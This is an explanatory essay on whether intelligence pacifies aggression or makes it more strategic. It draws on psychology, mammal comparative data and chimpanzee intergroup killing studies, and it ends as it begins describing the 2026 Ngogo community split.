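# Whether greater intelligence brings less aggression or more strategic aggression

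## Two kinds of aggression and what intelligence could do to each

Most psychologists define aggression as behaviour that one individual directs at another in order to harm it, when the other wants to avoid the harm. This includes both a shove in a playground and a massacre. People have long disagreed about whether intelligence reduces aggression, and both views are plausible. A clever animal should notice that fighting is risky and find a safer way to get what it wants, but it should also be good at picking a victim, gathering allies and waiting for the right moment. More recently, people have begun to disagree about machines too. Some researchers expect very capable AI systems to seek control over people, and others see no reason why they should.

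Anyone asking whether intelligence goes with more or less aggression has to specify which kind of aggression they mean. In *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, the primatologist Richard Wrangham (2019) compares people with chimpanzees on aggression both within and between groups. Aggressive conflict within groups is between a hundred and a thousand times rarer among people than among wild chimpanzees, but attacks between groups kill mobile hunter-gatherers and chimpanzees at rates of the same order of magnitude.

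One problem with a single total for aggression is that it counts slaps and killings together. Mild aggression means threats, chases and fights that do not kill. Lethal aggression means killing members of one's own species, whether adults or infants. Attacks also differ in how they come about, and Wrangham (2018), in *Two types of aggression in human evolution*, argues that a long debate about human nature went wrong by ignoring this difference. Thomas Hobbes and T. H. Huxley stressed human violence, while Jean-Jacques Rousseau and Peter Kropotkin stressed human gentleness. Wrangham thinks both camps were partly right because they were describing different kinds of aggression.

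### Reactive and proactive aggression

Reactive aggression is an impulsive, emotional attack in response to a threat, frustration or provocation, such as punching a stranger for spilling a drink. Proactive aggression is a deliberate attack made to gain something, such as waiting until a shopkeeper is alone and then robbing him. Proactive attackers usually strike when they expect to win with little risk or effort.

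Wrangham told the journalist Curtis Abraham, in *The evolution of human aggression*, that reactive aggression tends to be defensive and proactive aggression offensive. Reactive aggression stops a competitor from taking food or challenging for status. An individual may use proactive aggression to kill an infant or to get something when another individual is in the way.

*Affective and predatory violence* (Meloy, 2025) lists ten criteria that forensic psychologists use to tell the two apart after the event. It uses "affective" for roughly what Wrangham calls reactive and "predatory" for proactive. The affective attacker wants the threat to go away. He flushes, tenses, breathes fast, postures and shouts, tires within seconds or minutes, and may hit a bystander who steps in. The predatory attacker gives no bodily warning, keeps to his chosen target and feels little or nothing at the time. He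 might want money, revenge, sex or territory, and he can prepare for hours or years. Meloy cites FBI research in which 62% of a sample of active shooters had planned for between one and 24 months.

Much of the evidence that reactive and proactive aggression are different processes in the brain comes from cats and rodents. In early experiments, a threatened cat raised its fur, arched its back and made a lot of noise, while a hunting cat stayed low and silent, then struck precisely at its prey's head. Wrangham told Abraham that later work on rats and mice showed that both kinds of attack activate the same regions, including the hypothalamus and the amygdala, but along different pathways within them. In cats, connections between the pathways let one kind of aggression inhibit the other. In the Harvard Gazette's *How violence pointed to virtue*, Wrangham concludes from this that natural selection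 can change the two kinds independently, and that breeders can produce rats with more proactive aggression and less reactive aggression.

The evidence for that conclusion is stronger for rats than for people. A cat kills a mouse for food, and killing one's own kind may not depend on the same mechanisms. Meloy links the two by tracing predatory violence to hunting, but he also says that there are very few brain-imaging studies of violent people and that their results still need validation. Wrangham, too, says that the biology of proactive aggression is less well known than that of reactive aggression.

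According to Wrangham, people and chimpanzees have a high propensity for proactive aggression compared with many primates, but bonobos, the chimpanzee's closest relatives, do not. Chimpanzees also have a high propensity for reactive aggression, while people have a low one and are more like bonobos in this respect. Even so, Wrangham told Abraham that bonobos show reactive aggression at hundreds of times the human rate. He was also more tentative with Abraham about proactive aggression in bonobos, calling it uncertain and possibly absent.

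Later work has cast further doubt on the bonobo's position. Dunham reported for Reuters in March 2026 that a study of 22 zoo groups found no difference between bonobos and chimpanzees in the overall rate of aggressive behaviour. But a count of charges, bites and slaps does not separate provoked attacks from planned ones, so the finding bears more on how mild-mannered bonobos are than on whether they plan attacks. Wherever bonobos belong, people are far less prone than chimpanzees to provoked attacks and similarly prone to planned ones, and no single rule linking intelligence to aggression as a whole can explain both.

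### Attacks that mix the two

The psychologists Brad Bushman and Craig Anderson argued in 2001 that their field should abandon the distinction, at least for people. They used the terms "hostile" and "instrumental" aggression, which overlap heavily with reactive and proactive aggression. They granted that the distinction had helped early theories and still captured important features of aggression in other animals. But they objected that it confuses the motive for an attack with the amount of conscious control behind it, and that it has no place for an attack with several motives. *Maladaptive Aggression* (Connor, Newcorn and colleagues, 2019) repeats the standard example, the 1999 massacre at Columbine High School. The killers planned it and acted coldly, but they also acted out of anger and a wish to hurt people.

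Aggression for gain can also become automatic. A person who regularly gets his way by force may come to use it out of habit, so quickly that it looks impulsive. Anderson and Huesmann (2003), in *Human Aggression*, use such cases to argue for describing each attack by degree: how much hostile feeling it involves, how automatic it is, how far the ultimate goal is to hurt the victim or to benefit the attacker, and how much the attacker considered the consequences.

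The usual reply is to keep the two terms but stop assigning every attack or attacker to only one of them. Hutten, van Horn and colleagues (2024), in *Neuropsychological assessment of aggressive offenders*, report that researchers now favour treating each kind as a separate dimension, so that one person can be high on both, low on both, or high on only one. They think the terms are still useful because the two kinds go with different traits. Reactive aggression goes with impulsivity, strong emotional reactions, weak executive functioning (the mental skills used in planning and self-restraint) and a readiness to see hostility in what others do. Proactive aggression goes with callousness, a lack of moral emotions and low bodily arousal. Meloy also describes the theory as bimodal rather than categorical, although his ten criteria come in pairs.

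Studies of adolescents fit this reply fairly well. Maneiro, Argudo and Gómez-Fraguela (2022), in *Distinctiveness of Reactive and Proactive Aggression from a Variable- and Person-based Approach*, studied 231 juvenile offenders and 321 other young people. Their factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for items that rise and fall together, separated reactive from proactive aggression. When they sorted the young people themselves, however, they found a group low in aggression, a group with moderate reactive aggression and a mixed group with the most severe problems, but no purely proactive group. *Proactive and Reactive Aggression Subgroups in Typically Developing Children* puts the mixed group at about 10% of adolescents in the community.

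The two kinds of aggression seem to be dimensions rather than types of person, and the cold schemer who never loses his temper looks rare, at least among teenagers. That is a reason not to treat him as the typical violent human. His rarity is less of a problem for using the distinction to ask about intelligence, because planning can accompany anger, and intelligence can plausibly improve planning. The Columbine attack, for example, involved a great deal of planning, whatever anger lay behind it. Applying the distinction to animals raises a more practical problem, because observers cannot ask a chimpanzee why it attacked. They have to judge from whether anything provoked it, whether it approached quietly, and whether the attackers outnumbered the victim.

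### Intelligence, disposition and domination

Intelligence is the ability to find effective ways to achieve goals in varied situations. Researchers don't measure this ability directly. They use brain size to compare species and test scores to compare people, and both are imperfect measures. The definition does not specify which goals an intelligent agent has. If it included kindness or ambition, it would settle by definition whether intelligent agents are peaceful.

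A disposition is what an agent tends to do when it has a choice, as opposed to what it is able to do. A locksmith may be able to open most of the front doors on his street but never burgle a house there. Inferring a disposition from behaviour is hard because behaviour also depends on circumstances. Anderson and Huesmann treat every aggressive act as the joint result of a person's propensity and the situation, and observe that the right situation can lead most people to act aggressively. An animal that never attacks may be unwilling to, or may never have met a rival weak enough to be worth attacking.

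Dominance and domination are also different. Dominance is high rank within a group, which an individual shows by winning conflicts or receiving submission. Wrangham writes that among chimpanzees, gorillas and savanna baboons, the top male gains his rank by beating other males one at a time. A male bonobo usually reaches the top through his mother's support, and human leaders depend on coalitions. Domination means taking lasting control over others, or over what they need, against their will. An army that seizes a neighbouring people's farmland has achieved domination, whatever rank its soldiers hold at home. Evidence that clever animals compete for rank therefore does not show that cleverness leads to domination.

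Coalitional aggression is an attack by two or more individuals acting together, as in an army or a raiding party. It can be reactive rather than planned, as when a troop of monkeys mobs an intruder in a sudden rage.

### Three hypotheses

There are at least three things that intelligence might do to aggression:

1. Intelligence pacifies. More intelligent agents want to attack less, or restrain themselves more, and both kinds of aggression decline.
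2. Intelligence makes aggression more strategic. Impulsive attacks become rarer, while planned attacks, often by coalitions, become more common or more deadly.
3. Intelligence leaves the motive alone and only improves the means. What an agent wants determines whether it attacks, and intelligence affects how well the attack goes.

Self-control is probably the most natural way for intelligence to reduce aggression. Wrangham's 2019 review accepts that species with bigger brains have stronger self-control, and an animal that can hold back should get into fewer pointless fights. But self-control also lets an animal wait for a good moment to attack. *Honor in the Wild*, drawing on Wrangham's work, argues that in human evolution self-control allowed people to reduce their reactive aggression and also increased their capacity for proactive aggression. Evidence that intelligent animals control themselves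 better therefore supports the pacifying and strategic hypotheses equally.

Wrangham does not think self-control can explain why people became so much less reactively aggressive, because it doesn't explain what kept violent males in check. He calls this change self-domestication, an evolutionary decline in reactive aggression without selective breeding by another species. He thinks its key cause was language, which let weaker males conspire against domineering ones.

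Other evidence would better distinguish between the hypotheses. If killing and quarrelling both fell steadily as intelligence rose, across species or across people, that would favour the pacifying hypothesis. If quarrels fell while planned killing held steady or grew, that would favour the strategic one. If two species had similar intelligence but very different levels of violence, the difference would have to come from something else, such as what they want or what their surroundings reward. The idea that intelligence improves only the means predicts such cases.

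### Ten encounters

A small calculation shows how easily the hypotheses can be confused. Suppose an animal meets ten rivals in a season. Winning a fight is worth 10, and losing costs 30, because injuries are dangerous. Nine of the rivals are its equals. The tenth is alone at a moment when the animal has companions, so its chance of winning is 95%. The expected value of a fight is the chance of winning times the gain, minus the chance of losing times the cost:

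- An even fight is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −10.
- The lopsided fight is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 30 = 9.5 − 1.5 = +8.

An animal that always fights can expect 9 × (−10) + 8 = −82 over the season. A planner that can judge the odds and walk away fights once and expects +8. With these payoffs, a fight is worth starting only when the chance of winning is above 75%, because at 75% the expected gain and expected loss are both 7.5.

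Planning has cut the number of attacks from ten to one and raised the share that succeed from about 55% to 95%. The animal still attacks whenever attacking is to its advantage, so counting only fights would give the false impression that intelligence had made it peaceful. Wrangham describes a similar rule in chimpanzee raids, where the attackers wait for odds of about five to one. He finds this somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that we should not expect proactive violence where power is balanced.

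This reassuring result assumes that the odds and payoffs are fixed, and a good planner may be able to change them. Suppose it recruits allies and turns five of the nine even encounters into lopsided ones. It now attacks six times and expects +48. Or suppose it finds a safer way to fight, so that a loss subtracts only 5. An even fight is then worth 5 − 2.5 = +2.5, and the planner attacks all ten rivals, as the hothead did. In this example, intelligence reduces the number of attacks if the planner only chooses among existing opportunities, but can increase it if the planner also creates new ones.

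The example also assumes that the planner loses nothing by walking away, which is often untrue. If backing down meant losing food worth 15, the planner would choose an even fight at −10. This is roughly the defensive role that Wrangham assigns to reactive aggression, and it is a reason not to treat every hot-tempered fight as a failure of intelligence.

All these figures are invented, so they can show what is possible but not how often it happens. They also show that the decision to attack depends heavily on the value of winning, which was set independently of the planner's skill. If that value is zero, even the lopsided fight is worth 0 − 1.5 = −1.5, so the same planner, with the same skill at reading the odds, never attacks.

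## Which mammals and primates kill their own kind

Testing the pacifying and strategic hypotheses in other animals requires counts of killings across many species. In *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*, Gómez, Verdú and colleagues (2016) gathered reports of more than four million deaths in 1,024 mammal species and calculated the percentage of each species' deaths that were caused by its own members.

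On average, about 0.3% of deaths were killings by a member of the same species. Such killing was recorded in nearly 40% of the species, and the true share is probably higher because information on many species is missing. It was common among primates and uncommon among bats, whales, and rabbits and hares. It was also more common in social species and in territorial ones, as expected, since animals that live together or defend borders have more occasions to fight.

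These percentages from Gómez and colleagues include deaths from infanticide, cannibalism and fights over mates or territory, but also deaths from accidental injuries and of young abandoned by their mothers. A species could therefore score high without much proactive aggression. According to Live Science's *Do Animals Murder Each Other?*, most mammals killed by their own kind are infants, and humans are among the few species, along with wolves, lions and spotted hyenas, that routinely kill adults.

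### The 2% prediction for humans

The same team also estimated how violent people would be, based only on their place in the mammal family tree. The method works because related species tend to resemble each other, to a degree measured by a statistic called Pagel's lambda. Lambda is 0 if close relatives are no more alike in their rate of killing than distant ones, and 1 if they are as alike as they would be had the rate drifted at random along the branches of the tree. For killing, lambda was about 0.6, so ancestry is informative, but close relatives can still differ a lot, as chimpanzees and bonobos do.

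Gómez and colleagues estimated what share of human deaths would be killings by other humans, without using human data. They calculated the rate at the point where the human branch splits from the rest of the evolutionary tree, giving close relatives more weight than distant ones. The estimate was 1.9% of deaths based on ancestry alone and 2.1% when they also accounted for people being social and territorial. The average, 2%, is nearly seven times the figure for mammals in general. Similar estimates were 2.3% for the ancestors around the origin of the primates and 1.8% for the ancestor of the apes.

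Those early primates had small brains. If the reconstruction is roughly right, the human lineage had a high rate of killing long before it had high intelligence, and the rate did not rise further between those primates and the first apes.

The team then compared the prediction with records from about 600 human populations, from the Palaeolithic to the present, and it matched the records for prehistoric people. The match is relevant to intelligence because the prediction used no information about brains. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, so if intelligence strongly increased or decreased killing, the figure for prehistoric people should have been well above or below 2%. I would not rely too heavily on the match, though.

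 Rates varied widely within each period, and a skeleton shows a violent death only if the weapon damaged bone.

After prehistory, the human rate rose well above 2% and then fell. National Geographic gives the team's figures as 12% of deaths in the medieval period and 1.33% in the last century. Chiefdoms, which are ranked societies usually built on kinship, had rates above the prediction, while states had rates below it. Gómez and colleagues attribute the low rates to states' monopoly on the legitimate use of force. Population density was lower in the violent periods than it is now, so crowding does not explain them.

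A ninefold fall within several centuries is far too fast for brain evolution to explain, so something other than inborn intelligence can evidently change a species' rate of killing. But people's knowledge and social organisation did change over that time, and intelligence presumably contributed to both.

### Which mammals kill adults

Infants are easy victims, so the killing of adults is a better place to look for strategy. Gómez, Verdú and González-Megías (2021), in *Killing conspecific adults in mammals*, found reports of it in 352 of nearly 1,400 species. Males had killed adults in 320 species and females in 133. The three biologists then tested seven traits that might predict such killing:

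- a size difference between the sexes
- males mating with several females
- group size
- population density
- infanticide
- meat-eating
- weapons, such as antlers, that members of one sex use against each other

Males were more likely to kill adults in species where they are bigger than females and in species where they have natural weapons. Males killed adults in 37% of species with such weapons and 16% of species without them. The biologists conclude that most of these deaths are incidental, occurring when two males fight over mates and one dies of his wounds. Females killed adults in 24% of species that practise infanticide but only 4% of others, which suggests that mothers kill to defend their young. Competition between females over breeding could also explain that pattern. Either way, most of this killing looks closer to reactive aggression than to a planned attack.

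The team found records of deliberate killing of adults in only 47 species, of which 24 were rodents, 13 primates and 10 carnivores. "Deliberate" here covers both killing for food and attacks on neighbouring groups. Rodents, which are not known for large brains, make up about half the list, but they are also the largest order of mammals, so one would expect many of them on almost any list of mammal species.

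### Quarrelsome species and lethal ones

Majolo, Wakes and Ruta (2026), in *Origins of violence*, tested the common assumption that killing is the far end of a scale that starts with threats and shoves. They studied 100 kinds of wild, group-living primates, including humans, and separated five types of aggression: mild aggression within groups, mild aggression between groups, killing adults within groups, killing adults between groups, and infanticide.

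Animals killed infants in 65% of the species, adults from other groups in 22%, and adults from their own group in 19%. Mild aggression was far more common. On average, it occurred in about half of encounters between groups, and each animal started a mild conflict within its group about once every six hours.

The researchers then estimated how strongly the types had evolved together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The estimates below account for ancestry, group size, sex ratio, the size difference between the sexes, a leafy diet and territoriality.

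| Pair of behaviours | Estimated correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mild aggression and killing adults, both between groups | 0.13 | −0.48 to 0.65 |
| Mild aggression and killing adults, both within groups | 0.07 | −0.53 to 0.63 |
| Killing adults between groups and within groups | 0.51 | 0.06 to 0.85 |
| Killing adults between groups and infanticide | 0.41 | −0.07 to 0.79 |
| Killing adults within groups and infanticide | 0.31 | −0.20 to 0.76 |

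The types of killing tend to occur together, especially among males, but mild aggression is not clearly linked to any of them. The intervals in the first two rows are very wide, so a moderate link in either direction remains possible. The data do not support using the rate of quarrelling to estimate the risk of killing.

A bigger weakness is that Majolo and colleagues could score killing only as present or absent, because too few field studies report rates. A monkey species in which observers once saw a male kill a rival gets the same score as chimpanzees, which kill their neighbours repeatedly. Species that have been watched for longer are also more likely to be scored "present". The team found killings of adults in seven species that the 2021 survey had listed as having none.

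Majolo and colleagues think intelligence could help with killing adults, because attackers have to cooperate and it helps to plan where to strike and how many companions to bring. But they suspect that other primates, except perhaps chimpanzees, mostly kill adults without planning, when chance separates a victim from its group. If they are right, most primate killing needs little of the foresight central to the strategic hypothesis.

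### Brain size and fighting

None of these three studies included brain size as a predictor, and no direct test of killing against brain size or cognitive scores has been found. This is a large gap, because such a test would bear most directly on the question.

The closest available evidence concerns mild aggression rather than killing. *Large brains and groups associated with high rates of agonism in primates* (Cowl and Shultz, 2017) compared how often adult females were involved in agonism, which covers aggression, submission and one animal displacing another, in 45 wild populations from 23 primate species. Females in larger-brained species had more of these encounters per hour. Cowl and Shultz had expected fewer, because a cleverer primate should be better at managing conflict. The result held for whole-brain volume, even after allowing for group size, and for the relative size of the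 neocortex, the outer part of the brain, which is heavily involved in reasoning and perception.

The result changes when one counts hostile encounters per pair of females. Brain size then made no clear difference, and pairs in larger groups clashed less, even though a female in a larger group can have more conflict overall. For example, if a female in a group of five has 0.8 hostile encounters an hour, she averages 0.2 with each of her four companions. If a female in a group of 21 has two an hour, she averages 0.1 with each of her 20 companions.

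This finding counts against the idea that intelligence makes animals more peaceful, but less than it first appears to, because the count includes females who step aside to avoid a fight. The direction of cause is also uncertain, and Cowl and Shultz favour the view that competition drove the evolution of larger brains. Majolo and colleagues give good reason not to assume that a finding about squabbles applies to killing.

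### Meerkats, ants, whales and orangutans

Individual species can at least show whether frequent killing requires a large brain, and whether a large brain is enough to produce it. Meerkats, African mongooses that weigh less than a kilogram, had the highest rate of killing their own kind among the 1,024 species in the 2016 survey. According to Science Focus' *Meerkats are the most murderous mammal on Earth*, other meerkats kill about 20% of them. Dominant females routinely kill the pups of lower-ranking females.

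Banded mongooses, which are relatives of meerkats, come closer to organised attack than a female killing pups in a burrow does. Whole packs fight neighbouring packs, and both adults and pups die. *Variation between species, populations, groups and individuals* (Morris-Drake, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) describes conflict between groups as widespread from primates to ants. In some ant species, thousands of workers, each with a brain smaller than a pinhead, fight a rival colony to the death. An ant can recognise a stranger by its scent and attack without any grasp of the wider battle. Coalitional killing therefore doesn't require foresight in individuals, although foresight may still make a difference in animals that have it.

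A sperm whale's brain weighs more than five times as much as a human's, yet Gómez and colleagues found almost no killing of adults among whales and dolphins. However, *Strategies, costs and counter-strategies to sexual coercion* describes a killer whale that helped her adult son kill an unrelated infant. Other killings may go unseen because whales spend most of their lives out of sight.

In other mammals as well as whales, a lack of recorded killings often reflects a lack of study. The 2021 survey began with 1,041 species in which nobody had recorded the killing of an adult, but most of these lacked suitable studies of how they lived and died. Removing those species left 195, and requiring more than 100 recorded deaths and more than two studies cut the number to 109. The findings about male size and weapons held up in these smaller samples.

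Science Focus reported that the 2016 survey contained no bat killings. Yet Knörnschild, Ueberschaer and colleagues had already watched a male white-throated round-eared bat repeatedly attack the pups in his harem (*Sexually Selected Infanticide in a Polygynous Bat*, 2011). One pup died, and the male then mated with its mother.

Orangutans have large brains, and reports of them killing each other are rare. Majolo and colleagues included only species that live in stable groups, so their figures don't cover orangutans, whose adults spend much of their time alone. An ape that usually travels alone has few allies to attack with and seldom has the chance to outnumber a rival. The rarity of reported killings could therefore reflect a gentle disposition or simply a lack of opportunity. Still, whales and orangutans show that a large brain does not by itself produce frequent killing.

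### How well brain size measures intelligence

All these comparisons treat a large brain as a sign of intelligence, which is a shaky assumption. *Beyond Brain Size* (Logan, Avin and colleagues, 2018) points out that brains of the same size can contain different numbers of neurons, and that parts of the brain can grow or shrink separately. Small local changes can also alter behaviour. Mice given the human version of FOXP2, a gene involved in language, did better on certain learning tasks without any gross change in brain size. Researchers also bred guppies whose relative brain size differed by about 15%. The large-brained and small-brained fish performed differently in learning tests, but nearly all the differences depended on the test or on the sex of the fish.

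Dunbar and Shultz (2023), in *Four errors and a fallacy*, attribute most of the contradictory findings to avoidable conceptual and statistical mistakes. One mistake is to treat something a large brain requires as the reason it evolved. For example, a large brain may help an animal find a rich diet, or the animal may need a rich diet to feed its brain. Researchers can make the same mistake about links between brain size and fighting. Conflict might favour larger brains, larger brains might change how animals fight, or life in large groups might encourage both larger brains and fighting.

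One way around the problem is to test the animals themselves. MacLean and colleagues (2014) gave two tasks to 567 animals from 36 species. In the first, an animal learned that food was always in one place, then watched someone move it. The animal failed if it searched the old place. In the second, it learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube, then had to do the same with a transparent tube instead of reaching straight for the visible food. Absolute brain volume best predicted success, while the size of a species' social group predicted it poorly.

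This gives brain size limited support as a measure of at least one ability. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* (2025) reports that the link between brain size and performance holds only among monkeys and apes, which were also the only animals to beat chance on the first task. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these birds do as well as great apes on the tube task, despite having far smaller brains.

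The tube task may not measure self-control in the everyday sense either. The corvid researchers call it motor self-regulation, meaning the ability to stop a movement, and reserve "self-control" for turning down a small reward now to get a larger one later. An animal would need something much closer to the second ability to put off an attack until the odds improved. MacLean and colleagues also did not measure aggression. Larger-brained primates do perform better on their tasks, but Cowl and Shultz found that females in larger-brained primate species had more hostile encounters, so whatever restraint these animals show on the tube task does not seem to keep them out of conflict.

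## Planned killing among chimpanzees

Majolo and colleagues named chimpanzees as a possible exception to their view that primates mostly kill adults without planning. Researchers have watched wild chimpanzees for more than sixty years, long enough to describe how the animals kill their neighbours and to ask how much they plan these killings.

The members of a chimpanzee community share a territory but rarely gather in one place. They travel in parties that change in size and membership through the day, an arrangement primatologists call fission-fusion. Males stay for life in the community where they were born, while females usually leave at adolescence. A party near the border might therefore be a dozen males who have known each other since infancy, or a mother alone with her baby.

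### From patrol to attack

A patrol is a trip by a party of mostly adult males to the edge of their territory or beyond. The encyclopedia entry *Chimpanzee Raiding* describes the party walking quietly, often in single file. They stop to listen and inspect droppings, nests and chewed food left by strangers. If they find nobody, they go home or continue further into the neighbours' range.

When the males hear strangers, they may bristle and embrace each other for reassurance. According to Wilson and Glowacki (2017), in *Violent Cousins*, what they do next depends mainly on how many males are in the party. Large parties are more likely to call back and approach. *Social support reduces stress hormone levels in wild chimpanzees across stressful events* describes an experiment in Uganda in which researchers set off this response artificially. An assistant hid about 100 metres from a resting party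 and imitated a chimpanzee's drumming by beating the roots of a tree seven times with his fists. In all four trials, the chimpanzees bristled, reassured each other and crept silently up to the tree before displaying aggressively.

A patrol typically retreats if it meets a party with two or more males. When both sides have many males, they may charge and chase each other, but these battles are rarely fatal. The patrol is most dangerous to a lone male or a mother with an infant. Some attackers pin an adult victim down while others bite, hit and kick it, and nobody has reported a serious injury to an attacking party. Attackers pull infants away from their mothers and often eat the infants. If the victim's companions call from nearby, the attackers may withdraw before killing it, although it may die of its injuries within days.

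Few encounters between chimpanzee groups end in a killing. In most, the two sides just call at each other from hundreds of metres apart. In the Taï Forest in Ivory Coast, the two sides saw each other in only 27% of encounters, and about 0.4% of all encounters involved a killing.

The silent approach and the choice of victim suggest proactive aggression. But unlike Meloy's predatory offender, the attackers aren't calm. They seek reassurance beforehand, and they may go on hitting and dragging the body after the victim dies. As in people, planning and strong emotion can occur in the same attack.

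### The imbalance-of-power hypothesis

Many animals compete with neighbouring groups and would gain from having fewer rivals, yet most chase rivals away instead of killing them. In 1991, Joseph Manson and Richard Wrangham proposed that whether animals kill their rivals depends on the risk to the attackers. Under their imbalance-of-power hypothesis, fission-fusion regularly leads a party of allied males to meet a lone stranger, whom they can kill at almost no risk to themselves. Animals that always travel in a tight group seldom get that chance. A patrol acts like the planner in the example of the ten encounters, which declines the nine even fights and takes the lopsided one.

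Wilson and Glowacki note that male chimpanzees avoid the edge of their territory unless many other males are with them, and are more likely to patrol in large parties. Communities also meet less often than they would by chance. If parties moved at random, the Kanyawara community in Uganda would meet its neighbours about 2.4 times a month. The observed rate is 0.67, so the chimpanzees are probably avoiding each other most of the time.

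There are exceptions, such as at Taï, where small parties sometimes attack larger ones, perhaps because fertile females are scarce and worth a greater risk. That explanation is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because one can explain almost any reckless attack by supposing that the potential gain was large. The hypothesis is strongest where researchers can measure the numbers on each side.

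### The 2014 count of killings

Those measurements come mostly from Wilson, Boesch and colleagues (2014), in *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies*. They pooled observations covering 426 years across 18 chimpanzee communities and 92 years across four bonobo communities. They counted 152 killings by chimpanzees in 15 communities, of which researchers observed 58, inferred 41 and suspected 53. They found only one suspected killing by bonobos.

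The main analyses left out the suspected cases, leaving 99 killings. Males made up 92% of the attackers. In 62 of the killings, the victim came from another community, even though chimpanzees rarely meet outsiders and could attack their own companions every day. Those 62 victims included 32 infants, 20 adult males and six adult females. In the 30 cases between communities where the researchers knew the numbers on both sides, attackers outnumbered defenders by a median of eight to one.

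That ratio alone does not prove that chimpanzees decide whether to attack based on the odds. They might attack at a wide range of odds but succeed in killing only when they have an overwhelming advantage. The evidence about when males patrol, approach and retreat makes this explanation less likely.

The other 37 killings happened within communities. Most of the victims were infants, but males sometimes gang up on an adult male of their own community, in attacks comparable to human executions.

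Wilson and colleagues also tested two explanations for why some communities kill more than others. On the adaptive explanation, killing is an evolved tactic that tends to increase the killers' reproductive success by winning them food, territory or mates. On the human-impact explanation, it is a side effect of people feeding chimpanzees, cutting down their forest or disturbing them in other ways. The researchers used three measures for each:

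| Human impact | Adaptive strategy |
|---|---|
| Whether people had regularly fed the community | Eastern or western chimpanzees |
| Size of the protected area | Number of adult males |
| Disturbance rating by the site's director | Population density |

The researchers compared 16 statistical models built from these measures. The best-supported model contained only the number of males and population density. It had a 40% probability of being the best in the set, compared with 5.9% for the model with all three human-impact measures, making it 6.8 times as likely to be the best. The highest rate of killing was at Ngogo, in Uganda's Kibale National Park, where nobody had fed the chimpanzees and disturbance was fairly low. There were no killings at Bossou, the site that people had changed most.

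Eighteen communities is a small sample, though, and the details depend on the cases included. Only density had a clear effect when Ngogo was left out, and only the number of males did when the suspected killings or the bonobos were added. A later study, *Intercommunity interactions and killings in central chimpanzees*, found that a community at Loango in Gabon killed 0.8 neighbours a year, a higher rate than at any other long-term site except Ngogo. The number of males and density evidently do not fully explain the killings, since the Loango community had only seven or eight adult males and about one chimpanzee per square kilometre, compared with a median of 3.3 across the sites in the 2014 survey.

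### Ferguson's case for human disturbance

R. Brian Ferguson, an anthropologist at Rutgers University, set out his objections in a 2014 Scientific American critique, *Anthropologist Brian Ferguson Challenges Claim that Chimp Violence is Adaptive*. He argues that human impact varies too much to be summarized in a few scores. At Budongo in Uganda, early logging improved the chimpanzees' food supply because the trees that grew back were more productive, while later logging seems to have harmed it. A four-point scale of habitat disturbance would not show this difference. Ferguson instead reconstructs the history of each site and looks for changes in human activity that came before the violence.

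He also argues that killing is too concentrated to be a normal chimpanzee strategy. Leaving out infants, he counts 29 observed or inferred victims of attacks between communities. Of these, 17 (59%) died in ten years during two conflicts, at Gombe in Tanzania and at Ngogo. That is 1.7 killings a year in those conflicts, compared with about 0.03 a year in the other 416 years of observation.

His other objection concerns the sex of the infants killed. He reasons that if males kill infants to weaken rivals and gain mates, they should kill outsiders' sons, who would grow up to be enemies, and spare their own community's sons. Among infants of known sex, 11 killings fitted this pattern and 13 did not. This objection is weaker than his point about concentration, because killing an infant of either sex could still benefit males, since a mother who loses her baby becomes fertile again sooner.

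Wilson and most of his co-authors replied in a letter that Horgan published in *Chimp-Violence Researchers Respond to Criticism on Cross-Check*. They point out that feeding by people is neither necessary nor sufficient for killing. Researchers had found evidence of lethal aggression at seven of the eight chimpanzee sites where nobody had provided food, and at the two sites where people had, killings continued long after feeding stopped. Baboons at Gombe have lived alongside the same people for almost as long as the chimpanzees, but nobody has seen them kill in coalitions. They also warn that reconstructing each site's history without fixed measures makes it easy to pick the facts that suit a theory.

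The two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Ferguson accepts that chimpanzees can kill neighbours without human interference and have no doubt done so. In his counter-reply, Scientific American's *Anthropologist Finds Flaw in Claim that Chimp Raids Are “Adaptive”*, he agrees that competition over resources is an important cause, but thinks that human disruption generally causes the most intense competition. He later defended the link with human impact in his book *Chimpanzees, War, and History* (2023). Wilson and colleagues accept that people can make competition worse, and said in 2014 that they did not yet have a definitive answer on whether the killing is adaptive.

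The statistical evidence favours Wilson and colleagues on the general pattern, although Ferguson is right that a few violent episodes strongly influence it. The dispute matters less to the question of intelligence than it might seem, because even if people change the reward for killing by logging and making food scarce, the chimpanzees still have to carry out the raids on their neighbours.

### What the Ngogo chimpanzees gained

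Eleven years after that exchange, *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (Wood, Watts and colleagues, 2025) supplied some of the missing evidence on reproduction. Between 1998 and 2008, the Ngogo chimpanzees killed at least 21 members of neighbouring groups, 13 of them in an area to the northeast. In 2009 they moved into that area, enlarging their territory by 6.4 square kilometres, or 22%.

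Wood and colleagues compared the three years before the expansion with three years starting eight months after it, to allow for pregnancy.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Births in three years | 15 | 37 |
| Chance that an infant died before age three | 41% | 8% |
| Expected offspring surviving to age three, for a female who lives to 50 | 2.2 | 7.4 |

After the expansion, the annual chance that a given female gave birth more than doubled, allowing for age, so an increase in the number of females of breeding age cannot fully explain the rise in births. The proportion of trees in fruit was no higher than before, so the forest had not become more fruitful. Wood and colleagues think that females ate better in the larger territory, and that infants were safer because the neighbours had fewer males left to attack them. The males benefited too, because they had fathered all the community's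 offspring.

This is the most direct evidence so far that killing neighbours can help more of a community's young survive. However, it comes from one expansion by one unusually large community, with no comparison group. The estimated risk of infant death was 5.7 times as high before the expansion as after it, but the 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 21.5. If the earlier years were unusually bad for infants, some of the improvement would have happened without the expansion.

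A benefit to the community also doesn't explain why an individual male joins in when he could stay at home and share the gains. Wilson and Glowacki note that males who patrol more tend to mate more. The extra mating might be a reward for patrolling, or strong, high-ranking males might do more of both.

### The community splits

The expansion may have made later conflict within the Ngogo community more likely. In April 2026, Aaron Sandel, a primatologist at the University of Texas at Austin, and his colleagues reported in *Science* that the community had split in two and that males from one group had then killed former companions in the other.

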